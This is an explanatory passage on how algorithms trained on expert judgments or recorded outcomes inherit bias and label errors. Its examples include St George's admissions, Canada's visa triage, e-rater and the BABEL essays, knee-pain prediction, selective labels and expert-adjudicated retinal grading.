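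The school may have been no worse than its rivals. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, although these figures do not show how many such people applied to each. The Independent later reported on two surveys of medical schools, one of which found that white applicants were about one and a half times as likely to get a place. This suggests that human selectors could discriminate without using a program.

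### Canada's visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, uses officers' past decisions to sort new visa applications. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, the department began in 2018 with models for online visitor visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it added a third model for all other countries.

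The system applies two sets of rules. Experienced officers wrote the first set, which sends complex cases straight to an officer, according to a brief to Parliament by the Bellissimo Law Group. Software derived the second set from past applications. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* describes the process, drawing on released government records. The software tries millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and looks for those that consistently went with approval or refusal. It arranges them in a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that divides applicants into smaller and smaller groups. The answers that lead to each final group become a rule.

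If an application fits a rule for routine cases, the system approves the applicant's eligibility for the visa. An officer then checks for security concerns and criminal history and makes the final decision. For all other applications, an officer also assesses eligibility. The system cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the system makes the eligibility step 87% faster for simple cases.

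Canadian departments must complete a questionnaire about the risks of such systems. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) published its results for visitor visas in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), along with a 2018 peer review by the National Research Council. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary inquiry, lists the system's impact level as 2 on a scale of 1 to 4. Some of the department's other tools do not copy decisions. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers a tool that approves eligibility for work permits using rules that officers wrote, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

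The system copies only approvals, so officers' past mistakes affect applicants unevenly. If officers were too lenient with a group, the system will approve more of its members. If officers were too harsh, the system will not refuse anyone, but that group may miss the fast route. Suppose the department automates approval for groups in which officers approved at least 95% of past applicants. In each of two groups, 97% of applicants would qualify on careful review, but officers wrongly refused one in 20 of the qualified applicants in the second group. Its past approval rate is then 92%. Everyone in the first group gets automatic approval of eligibility and nobody in the second does, although the groups are equally qualified.

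The second group then faces the same officers whose past decisions kept it off the fast route. In the Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that once the system flags a file as high-risk, officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse it. She also points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. Petra Molnar of York University's Refugee Law Lab told Daily Hive that relying on past decisions can perpetuate bias.

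IRCC replies that it trains officers to understand that the lack of automatic approval is not a reason to refuse an application. It also keeps the output of its separate fraud-detection tool from the officers who decide individual cases. Legal and policy experts check the rules for discrimination before the department uses them, and officers fully review some automatically approved applications.

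According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the department tests whether its tools' results are consistent with full human review. This can catch approvals that officers would not have made, but if officers are too harsh on some group, their reviews will wrongly support keeping its members off the fast route. To find this error, the department would need to have people with more time re-examine a sample of refusals without seeing the first officer's conclusion.

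No public evidence shows that the visitor visa models have copied a particular bias. The department keeps the rules secret, so outsiders can't test them as Collier tested the program at St George's. The harm from missing the fast route may also be small. *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis on these systems, cites a 2023 audit of a similar tool for sponsored spouses, in which processing times seem to have differed only slightly between automated and manual cases. A wrongful refusal is much worse for the applicant, but the officer makes that decision and might have made it without the model.

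### Automated essay scoring

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, developed a program called e-rater to score essays. It measures features such as grammatical errors, sentence variety, and word length and rarity. As Goldberg did with the psychologists' ratings, ETS finds the weights on these features that best reproduce the scores people gave to many past essays.

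Developers usually test such programs with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the program's scores with a human rater's, and penalizes a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. The formula is

*κ* = 1 − *D*/*D*₀.

Here *D* is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same essay. *D*₀ is what that average would be if someone shuffled the program's scores at random among the essays. A *κ* of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

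Suppose the rater's scores and the program's have the same average and a standard deviation of one point each. *D*₀ is then 2, the sum of the two variances. If the program matches the rater on 60% of essays and is one point off on the rest, *D* is 0.4 and *κ* is 0.8.

A program can have a high *κ* and still have serious faults. If one essay in 1,000 is nonsense that deserves a 1 and the program gives it a 6, *D* rises by 0.025 and *κ* falls only to about 0.79. Giving one test-taker in ten an extra half point has the same effect. If the test essays include no nonsense, *κ* can't show how the program would score nonsense.

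Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, and three students built the BABEL Generator in 2014 to show that e-rater could not recognize nonsense. The program takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical gibberish full of long, rare words. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes submitting 38 of its essays to a practice website for the GRE. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6, including one containing the claim that "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction". Fourteen of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the website's limit.

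Researchers at ETS confirmed the problem on a larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A newer version was stricter on some tasks, but its scores were still much higher than the essays deserved. The researchers then trained a detector to tell BABEL essays from real ones, and it made no mistakes in a test on 41,260 essays. Among 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100. Human raters had given nearly all of those the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

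They also argued that no student was likely to write like BABEL in an exam, and that on high-stakes tests a human rater would notice. According to Perelman, both e-rater and a person scored every GRE essay. If the two scores were close, the final score was their average. If not, a second person's score replaced e-rater's.

Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that does not exist. He argued that BABEL was a demonstration, and that the real risk is coaching schools teaching students to write longer essays with rarer words. The evidence for this risk is mixed. Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and at least 80% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

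E-rater gave nonsense high scores because it had learned features that go with good writing in ordinary essays and had no measure of whether the text made sense. It was not copying the raters' mistakes, since a human rater, tired or rested, would give such an essay the lowest score. If hurried raters reward length more than they would on reflection, e-rater would copy that habit, but BABEL does not test for it.

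The program also departed from human raters' scores, rather than copying them, for some groups of test-takers. It scored GRE essays from mainland China over half a point higher than human raters did on one task, and it scored African Americans' essays lower than they did. ETS researchers suggested that some Chinese students had memorized well-written passages that did not fit the question. Perelman adds that e-rater misses many errors with articles such as "a" and "the", but is good at detecting verb forms that differ from standard English. These gaps are harder for the GRE's procedure to catch than nonsense is, because a half-point difference may count as close agreement, and the final score would then include half of that difference.

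ETS could find all these faults by comparing scores within groups and testing unusual essays. Outsiders needed access to the program, which Perelman got by paying for practice tests. Another company, Pearson, refused to let him try its system.

Cahill and colleagues studied versions of e-rater from 2014 and 2016, which combined at most a dozen features. A modern language model would probably recognize BABEL's essays as nonsense. If developers trained it to match human scores, it could still learn the raters' systematic errors, and a high *κ* would not rule that out.

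### Scale and the appearance of objectivity

A program that replaces many people changes who bears their bias, even if it does not add any. Suppose ten assessors divide a school's applications equally, and one of them takes 15 points off for a foreign name. A tenth of the applicants with foreign names lose 15 points. A program that reproduces the assessors' average grading would take 1.5 points off every applicant with a foreign name. The penalty of up to 15 points at St George's therefore suggests that many assessors shared the bias, or that Franglen's adjustments exaggerated it.

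Shared errors also remove second chances. If five schools each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant, all five will do so about once in 3,000 cases. If they all use the same program with that error rate, all five will reject the applicant in one case in five. Human prejudices are not independent either, so the real difference would be smaller. But someone rejected by a national immigration system such as Canada's has no rival system to try, and may meet the same rules when applying again. Immigration News Canada reports that IRCC's automation has assessed more than 7 million applications across its programs since 2017.

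A biased official may also retire or reconsider, but a program keeps its weights until someone changes them. The program at St George's screened applicants for about four years, so if the estimate of 60 applicants a year held throughout, up to 240 people missed out on an interview.

People are also less inclined to question a program. Many staff at St George's treated its scores as beyond dispute, according to IEEE Spectrum. When Collier asked the dean how the school selected students, the dean said Collier would not understand the program. Franglen's defense to the committee made the bias seem respectable by presenting it as a finding from data.

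Applicants need to know how a decision was made in order to challenge it. Other critics say visa applicants rarely learn how the system sorted their files, and that the records they can request don't mention it. Applicants usually challenge a refusal by asking the Federal Court to review it, which is expensive. CJME, a Canadian radio station, reports that the court received more than 28,000 immigration cases in 2025, up from about 6,400 in 2020. Some lawyers attribute the increase partly to automation, while IRCC says many factors are involved.

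Courts have mostly examined the officer's decision rather than the software. In *Luk* (2024), a judge held that using algorithms to process applications is not in itself unfair. In the earlier *Haghshenas* case, the applicant blamed a refusal on Chinook, a tool that displays applications in a spreadsheet. The judge rejected the argument because the evidence showed an officer had made the decision, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. Tao argues that judges can't properly review such decisions without understanding the process behind them, and recommends writing procedural protections into immigration law.

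IRCC says it keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud. The BABEL essays show this is a real concern, because Perelman's team designed them largely from ETS's published descriptions of e-rater. But secrecy also prevents applicants from discovering unfair rules. An independent auditor could test the rules without publishing them, for example by changing an applicant's nationality and leaving everything else the same.

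That test is easier to run on a program than on a person. A human assessor may recognize the second application or behave better when watched, and can always give another reason for a rejection. At St George's, the commission could prove discrimination because Franglen had written the penalties into the code.

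## Training on outcomes instead of expert opinions

The most direct remedy for flawed expert labels is to replace the expert's opinion with a record of what happened. A bank can train a model on whether borrowers repaid, and a hospital can train one on whether patients recovered. Franglen could have fitted the St George's program to students' later exam results instead of the assessors' gradings. The assessors' prejudice would not have entered the program through its labels, although the examiners' prejudice might have.

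A system trained on outcomes learns to predict the ground truth rather than the expert's considered judgment, so it avoids the inversion problem without solving it.

In *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024) recommend training medical models on outcomes instead of clinicians' opinions wherever possible. They argue that treating clinicians' assessments as the truth limits models to current clinical performance. A model of the expert can do somewhat better than that, but it keeps the errors that experts share. The paper's main example is the study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues (2021) that Kleinberg and colleagues also relied on.

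### Predicting knee pain

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade misses painful damage inside it.

Pierson and colleagues used data on 4,172 American patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients had X-rays at up to five visits over four years and answered a questionnaire that scored the pain in each knee from 0 (worst) to 100. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these scores from the X-rays of 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

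The researchers still used the radiologists' opinions as an aid. The network's main target was pain, but during training it also had to predict each knee's grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded, such as bony growths. The researchers hoped this would steer it toward medically meaningful parts of the image.

The table shows the average difference in pain scores between groups of patients, first without adjustment and then among patients whose knees were rated equally bad by the radiologists or by the network.

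| Groups compared | No adjustment | Same radiologist's grade | Same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 points | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 4.9 points | 3.7 points |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's score accounted for 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%). The network's score also predicted pain better overall, explaining 16% of the variation (an R² of 0.16) compared with 10% for the grade. More than half of the racial gap remained, although the 2024 paper by Balagopalan and colleagues describes the network as having eliminated the disparities.

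Pierson and colleagues found that the network's score predicted pain better than the grade even among patients of the same race, income and education. This is evidence against the possibility that the network achieved its result just by recognizing Black patients from their X-rays and predicting more pain for them. The improvement also remained when they rounded the score to the grade's five levels. The rounded score agreed with the grade on only 49% of knees, so the network was ranking patients differently.

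The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of target. When the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients averaged 4.9 times as much. Changing the target therefore helped even without Black patients in the training data, but only about half as much.

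Pierson and colleagues compared their network with the radiologists' grades, but not with a second network trained on those grades. Such a network might have predicted pain better than the radiologists did simply by being more consistent. Their Methods section describes a network of the same design trained to predict the grade, but they used it only to check that their software worked. They report that it explained 87% of the variation in the grades, but not how well its predictions matched pain.

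A rough calculation suggests that consistency is not the main explanation. Even if the remaining 13% of the variation in grades were all random error by the radiologists, removing it would raise the grade's R² for pain only from 0.10 to about 0.115 (0.10/0.87), still well below 0.16.

Neural networks can also find patterns in X-rays that have nothing to do with the joint. In an analysis of more than 25,000 knee X-rays, researchers at Dartmouth Health and a veterans' hospital trained networks that appeared to predict whether a patient drank beer, according to Food Manufacturing's *AI Thought Knee X-rays Show if You Drink Beer*. They warned of this "shortcut learning." Pierson and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. Their score still predicted pain after they adjusted for the hospital, body weight, smoking, drinking and several other traits, although the relationship weakened by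 about a fifth. When they trained on four of the study's five sites and tested on the fifth, the score accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. They could not determine which features of the knee the network used, and they called for tests in other populations.

The effect on treatment is more speculative. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that offers knee replacement to patients with severe pain and severe arthritis. When the rule defined severe arthritis by the network's score instead of the usual X-ray grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. Whether surgery would relieve the newly eligible patients' pain is unknown. Surgeons replace joints mostly when the X-ray shows advanced arthritis by the usual standard, so there is little record of how well the operation works for other patients.

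The study shows that the grade misses some cause of pain, but it does not show that the radiologists' recorded grades differed from their considered judgment. A rested radiologist who applied the Kellgren–Lawrence scale carefully would probably give most of these knees the same grade, because the scale itself does not measure that cause.

### Testing for heart attacks

In the knee study, every patient had a pain score. Hospitals often learn an outcome only if a doctor orders a test, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, had to work around this when they studied how emergency physicians look for heart attacks. (The paper appeared in a journal in 2022.)

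A heart attack here means a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries. It is expensive and carries a risk of stroke and kidney failure, so physicians try to reserve it, and the stress tests that sometimes precede it, for patients likely to need it. At the large American hospital in the study, physicians ordered one of these tests in 2.9% of 246,265 emergency visits.

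Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict the result of testing from what the hospital knew when the patient arrived. They counted a result as positive if the patient then received a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. Cardiologists decide on those treatments, so the outcome still depends partly on expert opinion, but that opinion comes from a different doctor who has seen the heart much more clearly.

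Testing seemed worthwhile on average, at about $90,000 for each year of life it saved, but it cost $1.35 million per year of life among the fifth of tested patients whom the algorithm rated least likely to have a blockage. Overall, 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life, a common limit for good value. The evidence for this waste is strong because the hospital had the results of these tests.

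Physicians also left untested many patients whom the algorithm rated as high-risk. These patients had no test results to show who was right, and the physicians had information that the algorithm lacked, including electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Where ECGs were available, adding them to the algorithm lowered the estimated risk for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. The original predictions also implied that testing the high-risk patients whom physicians had passed over would find ten times as many blockages as physicians were finding, which is implausible.

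Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at an outcome that did not require a test: whether the patient died or had a serious heart problem in the next 30 days. Guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk exceeds 2%. Among the 0.15% of untested patients at highest risk, the rate was 15.6%. Physicians might have recognized the danger and considered these patients too frail to treat. But in a broader high-risk group, the rate was still 4.3% among untested patients who had not even received an ECG, a cheap test that physicians order at the slightest suspicion.

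Chance differences in staffing provided a further check, because staff on some shifts tested more readily than others and patients did not choose their shift. More testing made no detectable difference to patients on average. But high-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. This does not show that every high-risk patient should be tested, since some go untested on any shift.

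An algorithm trained on the physicians' decisions would have learned their systematic mistakes. The simple formula that best predicted whom physicians tested used 49 facts about the patient, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Physicians gave roughly the right weight to most of the facts they used but ignored many others, and they tested too many patients with obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

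### When the decision determines which outcomes are known

The missing test results are an example of selective labels, which are outcomes observed only when someone made a particular decision. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if the judge releases them.

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants look identical in a bank's records. A loan officer interviews them and lends to the 400 with convincing plans for repayment, of whom 20 (5%) default. Of the 600 the officer refuses, 180 (30%) would have defaulted. An algorithm trained on the bank's repayment records gives all 1,000 applicants a 5% chance of default. If the bank replaces the officer with the algorithm and lends to all 1,000 such applicants, 200 (20%) default.

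The usual test would not have revealed the problem. Loans held back from training also come from applicants whom the officer approved, so about 5% of them default, just as the algorithm predicts. To see what the records leave open, let *a* be the share of applicants who get a loan, *d*₁ their default rate, and *d*₀ the rate at which refused applicants would have defaulted. The default rate for all applicants is

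*d* = *a* × *d*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *d*₀.

The bank knows that *a* is 40% and *d*₁ is 5%, but *d*₀ could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 62%, no matter how many loans of this kind it has made.

Statisticians often correct unrepresentative records by weighting. If the bank lent to only one in ten applicants of some kind, each of those loans counts ten times in training. This works when the records contain everything that affected both the officer's decision and the applicant's chance of repaying. The records in the example don't, because the applicants' plans are private information. Weighting also fails when officers refuse every applicant of some kind, because the bank has no loans to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that standard corrections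 can fail in this way even without private information.

They propose filling such gaps with the experts' decisions. If experts almost always refuse a certain kind of applicant, the developer labels those applicants as likely to default. This makes sense if the experts agree because they know something, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the algorithm learns it.

Comparing decision-makers is another way to estimate the missing outcomes. Courts in New York City assign defendants to bail judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. Suppose that when judges release 60% of defendants, 10% of those released are arrested again, and that when judges release 80%, 15% are. If the trend continued, the rate for a judge who released everyone would be 20%. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used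 such differences to correct algorithms for the missing outcomes. They report that the corrected algorithms made more accurate predictions and no longer discriminated. The method depends on how reliably the trend extends to defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain.

### Ten ways to fill in a missing outcome

The choice among such corrections can determine what an algorithm recommends. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer showed this in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors see no chance that such a patient will wake, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can find out whether the doctors were right.

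The researchers had records of 2,676 patients from one American hospital. They knew the true outcome for 1,026, who either recovered or died despite continued treatment. Doctors had withdrawn life support from the other 1,650 (61.7%). A panel of 38 leading specialists from several countries had reviewed many of these cases and estimated each patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. For 1,428 patients, the researchers had estimates from three specialists.

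Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the unknown outcomes. They calculated each model's AUC, where 1 is a perfect ranking, on patients with known outcomes. For each model, they then counted the patients who had died after withdrawal and whose predicted chance of recovery was 1% or less, a level at which doctors often consider withdrawal.

| Treatment of the unknown outcomes | AUC on known outcomes | Patients with a predicted chance of 1% or less |
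|---|---|---|
| Leave these patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to similar patients with known outcomes | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use each specialist's estimate separately | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Average the specialists' estimates | 0.927 | 6.9% |
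| Use the most optimistic estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Use estimates only if the specialists agree whether the chance exceeds 1% | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Use estimates only if all the specialists say 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| The same, with extra weight for under-represented patients | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The ten scores are so close that a developer could not use them to choose a model. Yet the share of patients predicted to have almost no chance of recovery ranges from 0.6% to 52%, depending on the model. For 323 patients, or 19.6% of those with unknown outcomes, one model predicted a chance of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, with 74 patients in the bottom third for chance of recovery according to one model and the top third according to another.

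The 19.6% figure reflects the most extreme disagreement among ten models, and any two of them usually conflicted less. The largest conflict was between the model that assumed nobody would have recovered and the one that copied the most similar patient, which disagreed this sharply on 203 patients. The model that left out the unknown outcomes and the one that averaged the specialists' estimates disagreed this sharply on only two.

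Some of the spread also comes from how the researchers turned opinions into numbers. They recorded each estimate as the top of its range, so "very small chance" (1% to 5%) became 5%. If one specialist chose that answer and two said "no chance", the average was 1.7%, above the 1% cutoff. This helps explain why the models that used all the specialists' estimates put so few patients below the cutoff. It also illustrates the researchers' main point, because nothing in the data shows which conversion is correct.

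It is common in medical research to assume that none of the 1,650 would have recovered. The resulting label reflects the doctors' decision, though it looks like an outcome because the patient did die. If doctors were too pessimistic about some kind of patient, a model trained on these labels will predict that such patients never recover. Doctors who follow the model will then withdraw treatment from the next such patient, whose death will seem to confirm the prediction.

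### When the outcome measures the wrong thing

Complete records can also mislead if they measure something other than what users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the program automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrollment and referred those above the 55th for further consideration.

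The program's developers had trained it to predict patients' medical costs. Cost data are available for everyone, and costs rise with illness, but American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients the program rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

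The size of the error follows from the difference in spending per illness. If two patients cost the same but one has 26.3% more illnesses, spending per illness is about 21% lower for that patient (1/1.263 of the other's). A program that predicts cost perfectly would rate the two as equally in need, so better cost predictions would not fix the error.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those who received extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%. The program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions. The change reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*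 gives the reduction as 84%.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general way to look for such faults. It describes the recorded outcome as a proxy for the one users care about, and traces how past decisions, recorded facts and private information could each have affected that proxy. It identifies five sources of bias this way.

| Source of bias | How it arises | Example |
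|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the intended one | Medical cost stands in for illness |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | A patient looks low-risk because a stent prevented a death |
| Selective labels | The records show the outcome of only one possible decision | Nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
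| Selection bias | Past decisions leave some groups under-represented | A bank that rarely lent to young people has few records of their repayments |
| Confounding | Private information affected both the decision and the outcome | The loan officer approved applicants with convincing plans |

Measurement error can affect any task. The other four arise only when the decision can affect the outcome. For example, a radiologist's reading does not change whether a patient has cancer today, so an algorithm that predicts the cancer is free of intervention effects. But the reading may affect who has a biopsy, so an algorithm trained on biopsy results has selective labels.

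Guerdan and colleagues divide development into a measurement step, in which developers decide how to construct the target from the available records, and a prediction step, in which they train an algorithm to predict it. A held-back test set can check only the prediction step, because it contains the same proxy. Developers often skip the measurement step without noticing. In a table of earlier methods, Guerdan and colleagues list five papers on combining human and machine decisions that assume the proxy and the intended outcome are the same.

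They suggest several checks. One is to imagine an algorithm that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry its users. Users of the health-cost program would still worry that some sick patients receive too little care. Another check is to train on one outcome and test on others that should be related to it. The knee study did something similar and found that, among patients with equal pain at the start, those with worse network scores were more likely to have severe pain at later visits, and their arthritis grades worsened faster. Developers can also calculate how large the error in the proxy would have to be to overturn their conclusions.

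Researchers can also test a correction method by creating artificial data in which the true outcome is known, corrupting the labels, and checking whether the method recovers the true outcome. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers tend to build into these data the kind of error their method corrects, so good results may not carry over to real records.

### Judgments that no single outcome replaces

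An outcome usually captures only part of what an expert considers. Emergency physicians had to judge both whether an artery was blocked and whether the patient could tolerate treatment. Doctors who withdrew life support had heard from the family, but the researchers' data did not include what the family said. An algorithm trained on recovery can estimate the chance that a patient will wake, but not whether the patient would have wanted treatment to continue at those odds.

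Some tasks have no suitable outcome. No later event shows whether an essay's mark was right. St George's would have had exam results only for the students it admitted, and those results would have covered only some of what makes a good doctor. A visa approval can turn out badly if the visitor overstays, but nobody observes what a refused applicant would have done.

For cases like the coma patients, Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that developers stop predicting the outcome and predict something knowable that would still help the doctor, such as how specialists assessed similar patients or whether the specialists agreed. These assessments are available even when the outcome can never be known, but a system trained on them is again learning from expert opinion.

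## Getting better labels from experts

Developers who have to rely on expert opinion can still look for better opinions than those in the archive. A grade that three specialists agreed on after discussion is probably closer to their considered judgment than one that a single tired reader recorded. Statistical methods can also improve on single readings when the experts can't meet.

### Panels that discuss their disagreements

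Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced). In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared several ways of deciding on a grade. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently, then reviewed the ones they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication.

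The consensus grade was moderate or worse for 210 photographs. Working alone, each specialist had detected between 74% and 82% of these. A majority vote of the three detected 185 (88%), and the other 25 were found only through adjudication. Adjudication changed 113 of the majority's grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade.

Discussion has an advantage over voting when experts tend to miss things. An expert misses the nodules behind the heart 60% of the time, for example. If three such experts read each X-ray independently, at least two notice the nodule in only 35% of cases, so a majority vote finds fewer nodules than one expert does. But at least one notices it in 78% of cases and can point it out to the others. In the retina study, a second group of three ophthalmologists voted on the photographs. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, accounted for 36% of the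 differences between their majority vote and the specialists' consensus.

This kind of consensus resembles considered judgment, because it comes from the same experts after a second look. But the specialists also found gray areas in the grading scale and settled some disputes by agreeing on more precise definitions. In those cases they adopted a new convention, and each might have defined the grades differently after reflecting alone.

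The choice of labels also affected how good a program appeared to be. The table gives the AUC of three programs for detecting moderate or worse disease, measured against the specialists' majority vote and against their consensus.

| Reference standard | Earlier program | Earlier program with sharper images | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

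The majority vote made the earlier program look slightly better than the consensus did, so the improvement looked smaller. The difference was larger for mild or worse disease, where sharper images raised the AUC by only about 1% against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. This is probably because a microaneurysm may cover one pixel in the smaller images and about seven in the larger ones. A program that starts to detect microaneurysms is marked wrong if the labels have missed them.

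It is less clear how much adjudication improved the program itself. Krause and colleagues had consensus grades for 3,737 development images, compared with 1.67 million training images. They used these grades only to choose settings such as image size, but credit them with a substantial improvement. However, the new program also had more training data, larger images and a newer network design, and they did not compare it with a version tuned on majority votes. Stanley and colleagues' mammogram experiment is clearer evidence that good labels matter outside training. In that experiment, corrupted labels did most of their damage when the researchers set the cutoff.

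### Estimating each expert's error rate

Even without a panel, a hospital may have several readings of each case. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to combine such readings without knowing any of the right answers. They tried the method on anesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery. It has four steps:

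1. Guess the true answer for each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each labeler's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' theorem. With three labelers, the probability that *k* is the true answer is proportional to

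*π*(*k*) × *θ*₁(*k*) × *θ*₂(*k*) × *θ*₃(*k*).

Here *π*(*k*) is the share of all cases whose true answer is *k*. Each *θ*(*k*) is the chance that, if *k* were true, a labeler would give the answer they gave.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each read the same 1,000 X-rays, half of which show a fracture. Ana is wrong 10% of the time and the other two are each wrong 30% of the time, whether or not there is a fracture, and their errors are independent. The developer sees only their answers. On average, all three agree on 450 X-rays, Ana disagrees with the other two on 130, Ben does on 210, and Cleo does on 210.

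If the majority is always right, Ana is wrong on 13% of the X-rays, and Ben and Cleo on 21% each. Suppose only Ana reports a fracture on an X-ray. If there is a fracture, Ana is right and the others are wrong, and the probability of that is 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038. If there is no fracture, Ana is wrong and the others are right, and the probability is 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081. Fractures are as common as healthy bones here, so the chance that Ana is right is 0.038/(0.038 + 0.081), or 32%.

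The calculation now accounts for the chance that the majority is wrong, so everyone's estimated error rate rises, to 15% for Ana and 26% for the other two. In later rounds, Ana's rate falls while the others' keep rising. From the seventh round, by these estimates, Ana is more likely to be right than wrong when she disagrees with both others. The estimates eventually settle at the true rates of 10% for Ana and 30% for the other two.

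| Odd one out | X-rays | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Chance that the majority is right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 450 | 99% | 98% |
| Ana | 130 | 68% | 38% |
| Ben | 210 | 87% | 90% |
| Cleo | 210 | 87% | 90% |

The majority vote is right on 868 of the 1,000 X-rays, and the final labels are right on 900. The final labels match Ana's because the other two together never outweigh her.

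The full method estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it can detect that someone often misses fractures but rarely reports one that isn't there. *BayesPath* (2026) adapted it to an AI system that labels each pathology slide several times from different views. Without using the true labels, the method identified the system's main confusions, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle.

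Small data sets can produce implausible results. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the original procedure often estimates that a labeler never makes a particular kind of mistake, or always makes it. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that each labeler is right about 60% of the time.

### Modeling each doctor separately

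Developers can also leave the labels as they are and train the program to predict each expert's labels separately. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) did this with 126,522 retinal photographs graded by 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees, most of whom had seen only a small fraction of the images. Its network has 31 outputs, one to predict the grades of each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others combined. Training on an image adjusts only the outputs for the doctors who graded it.

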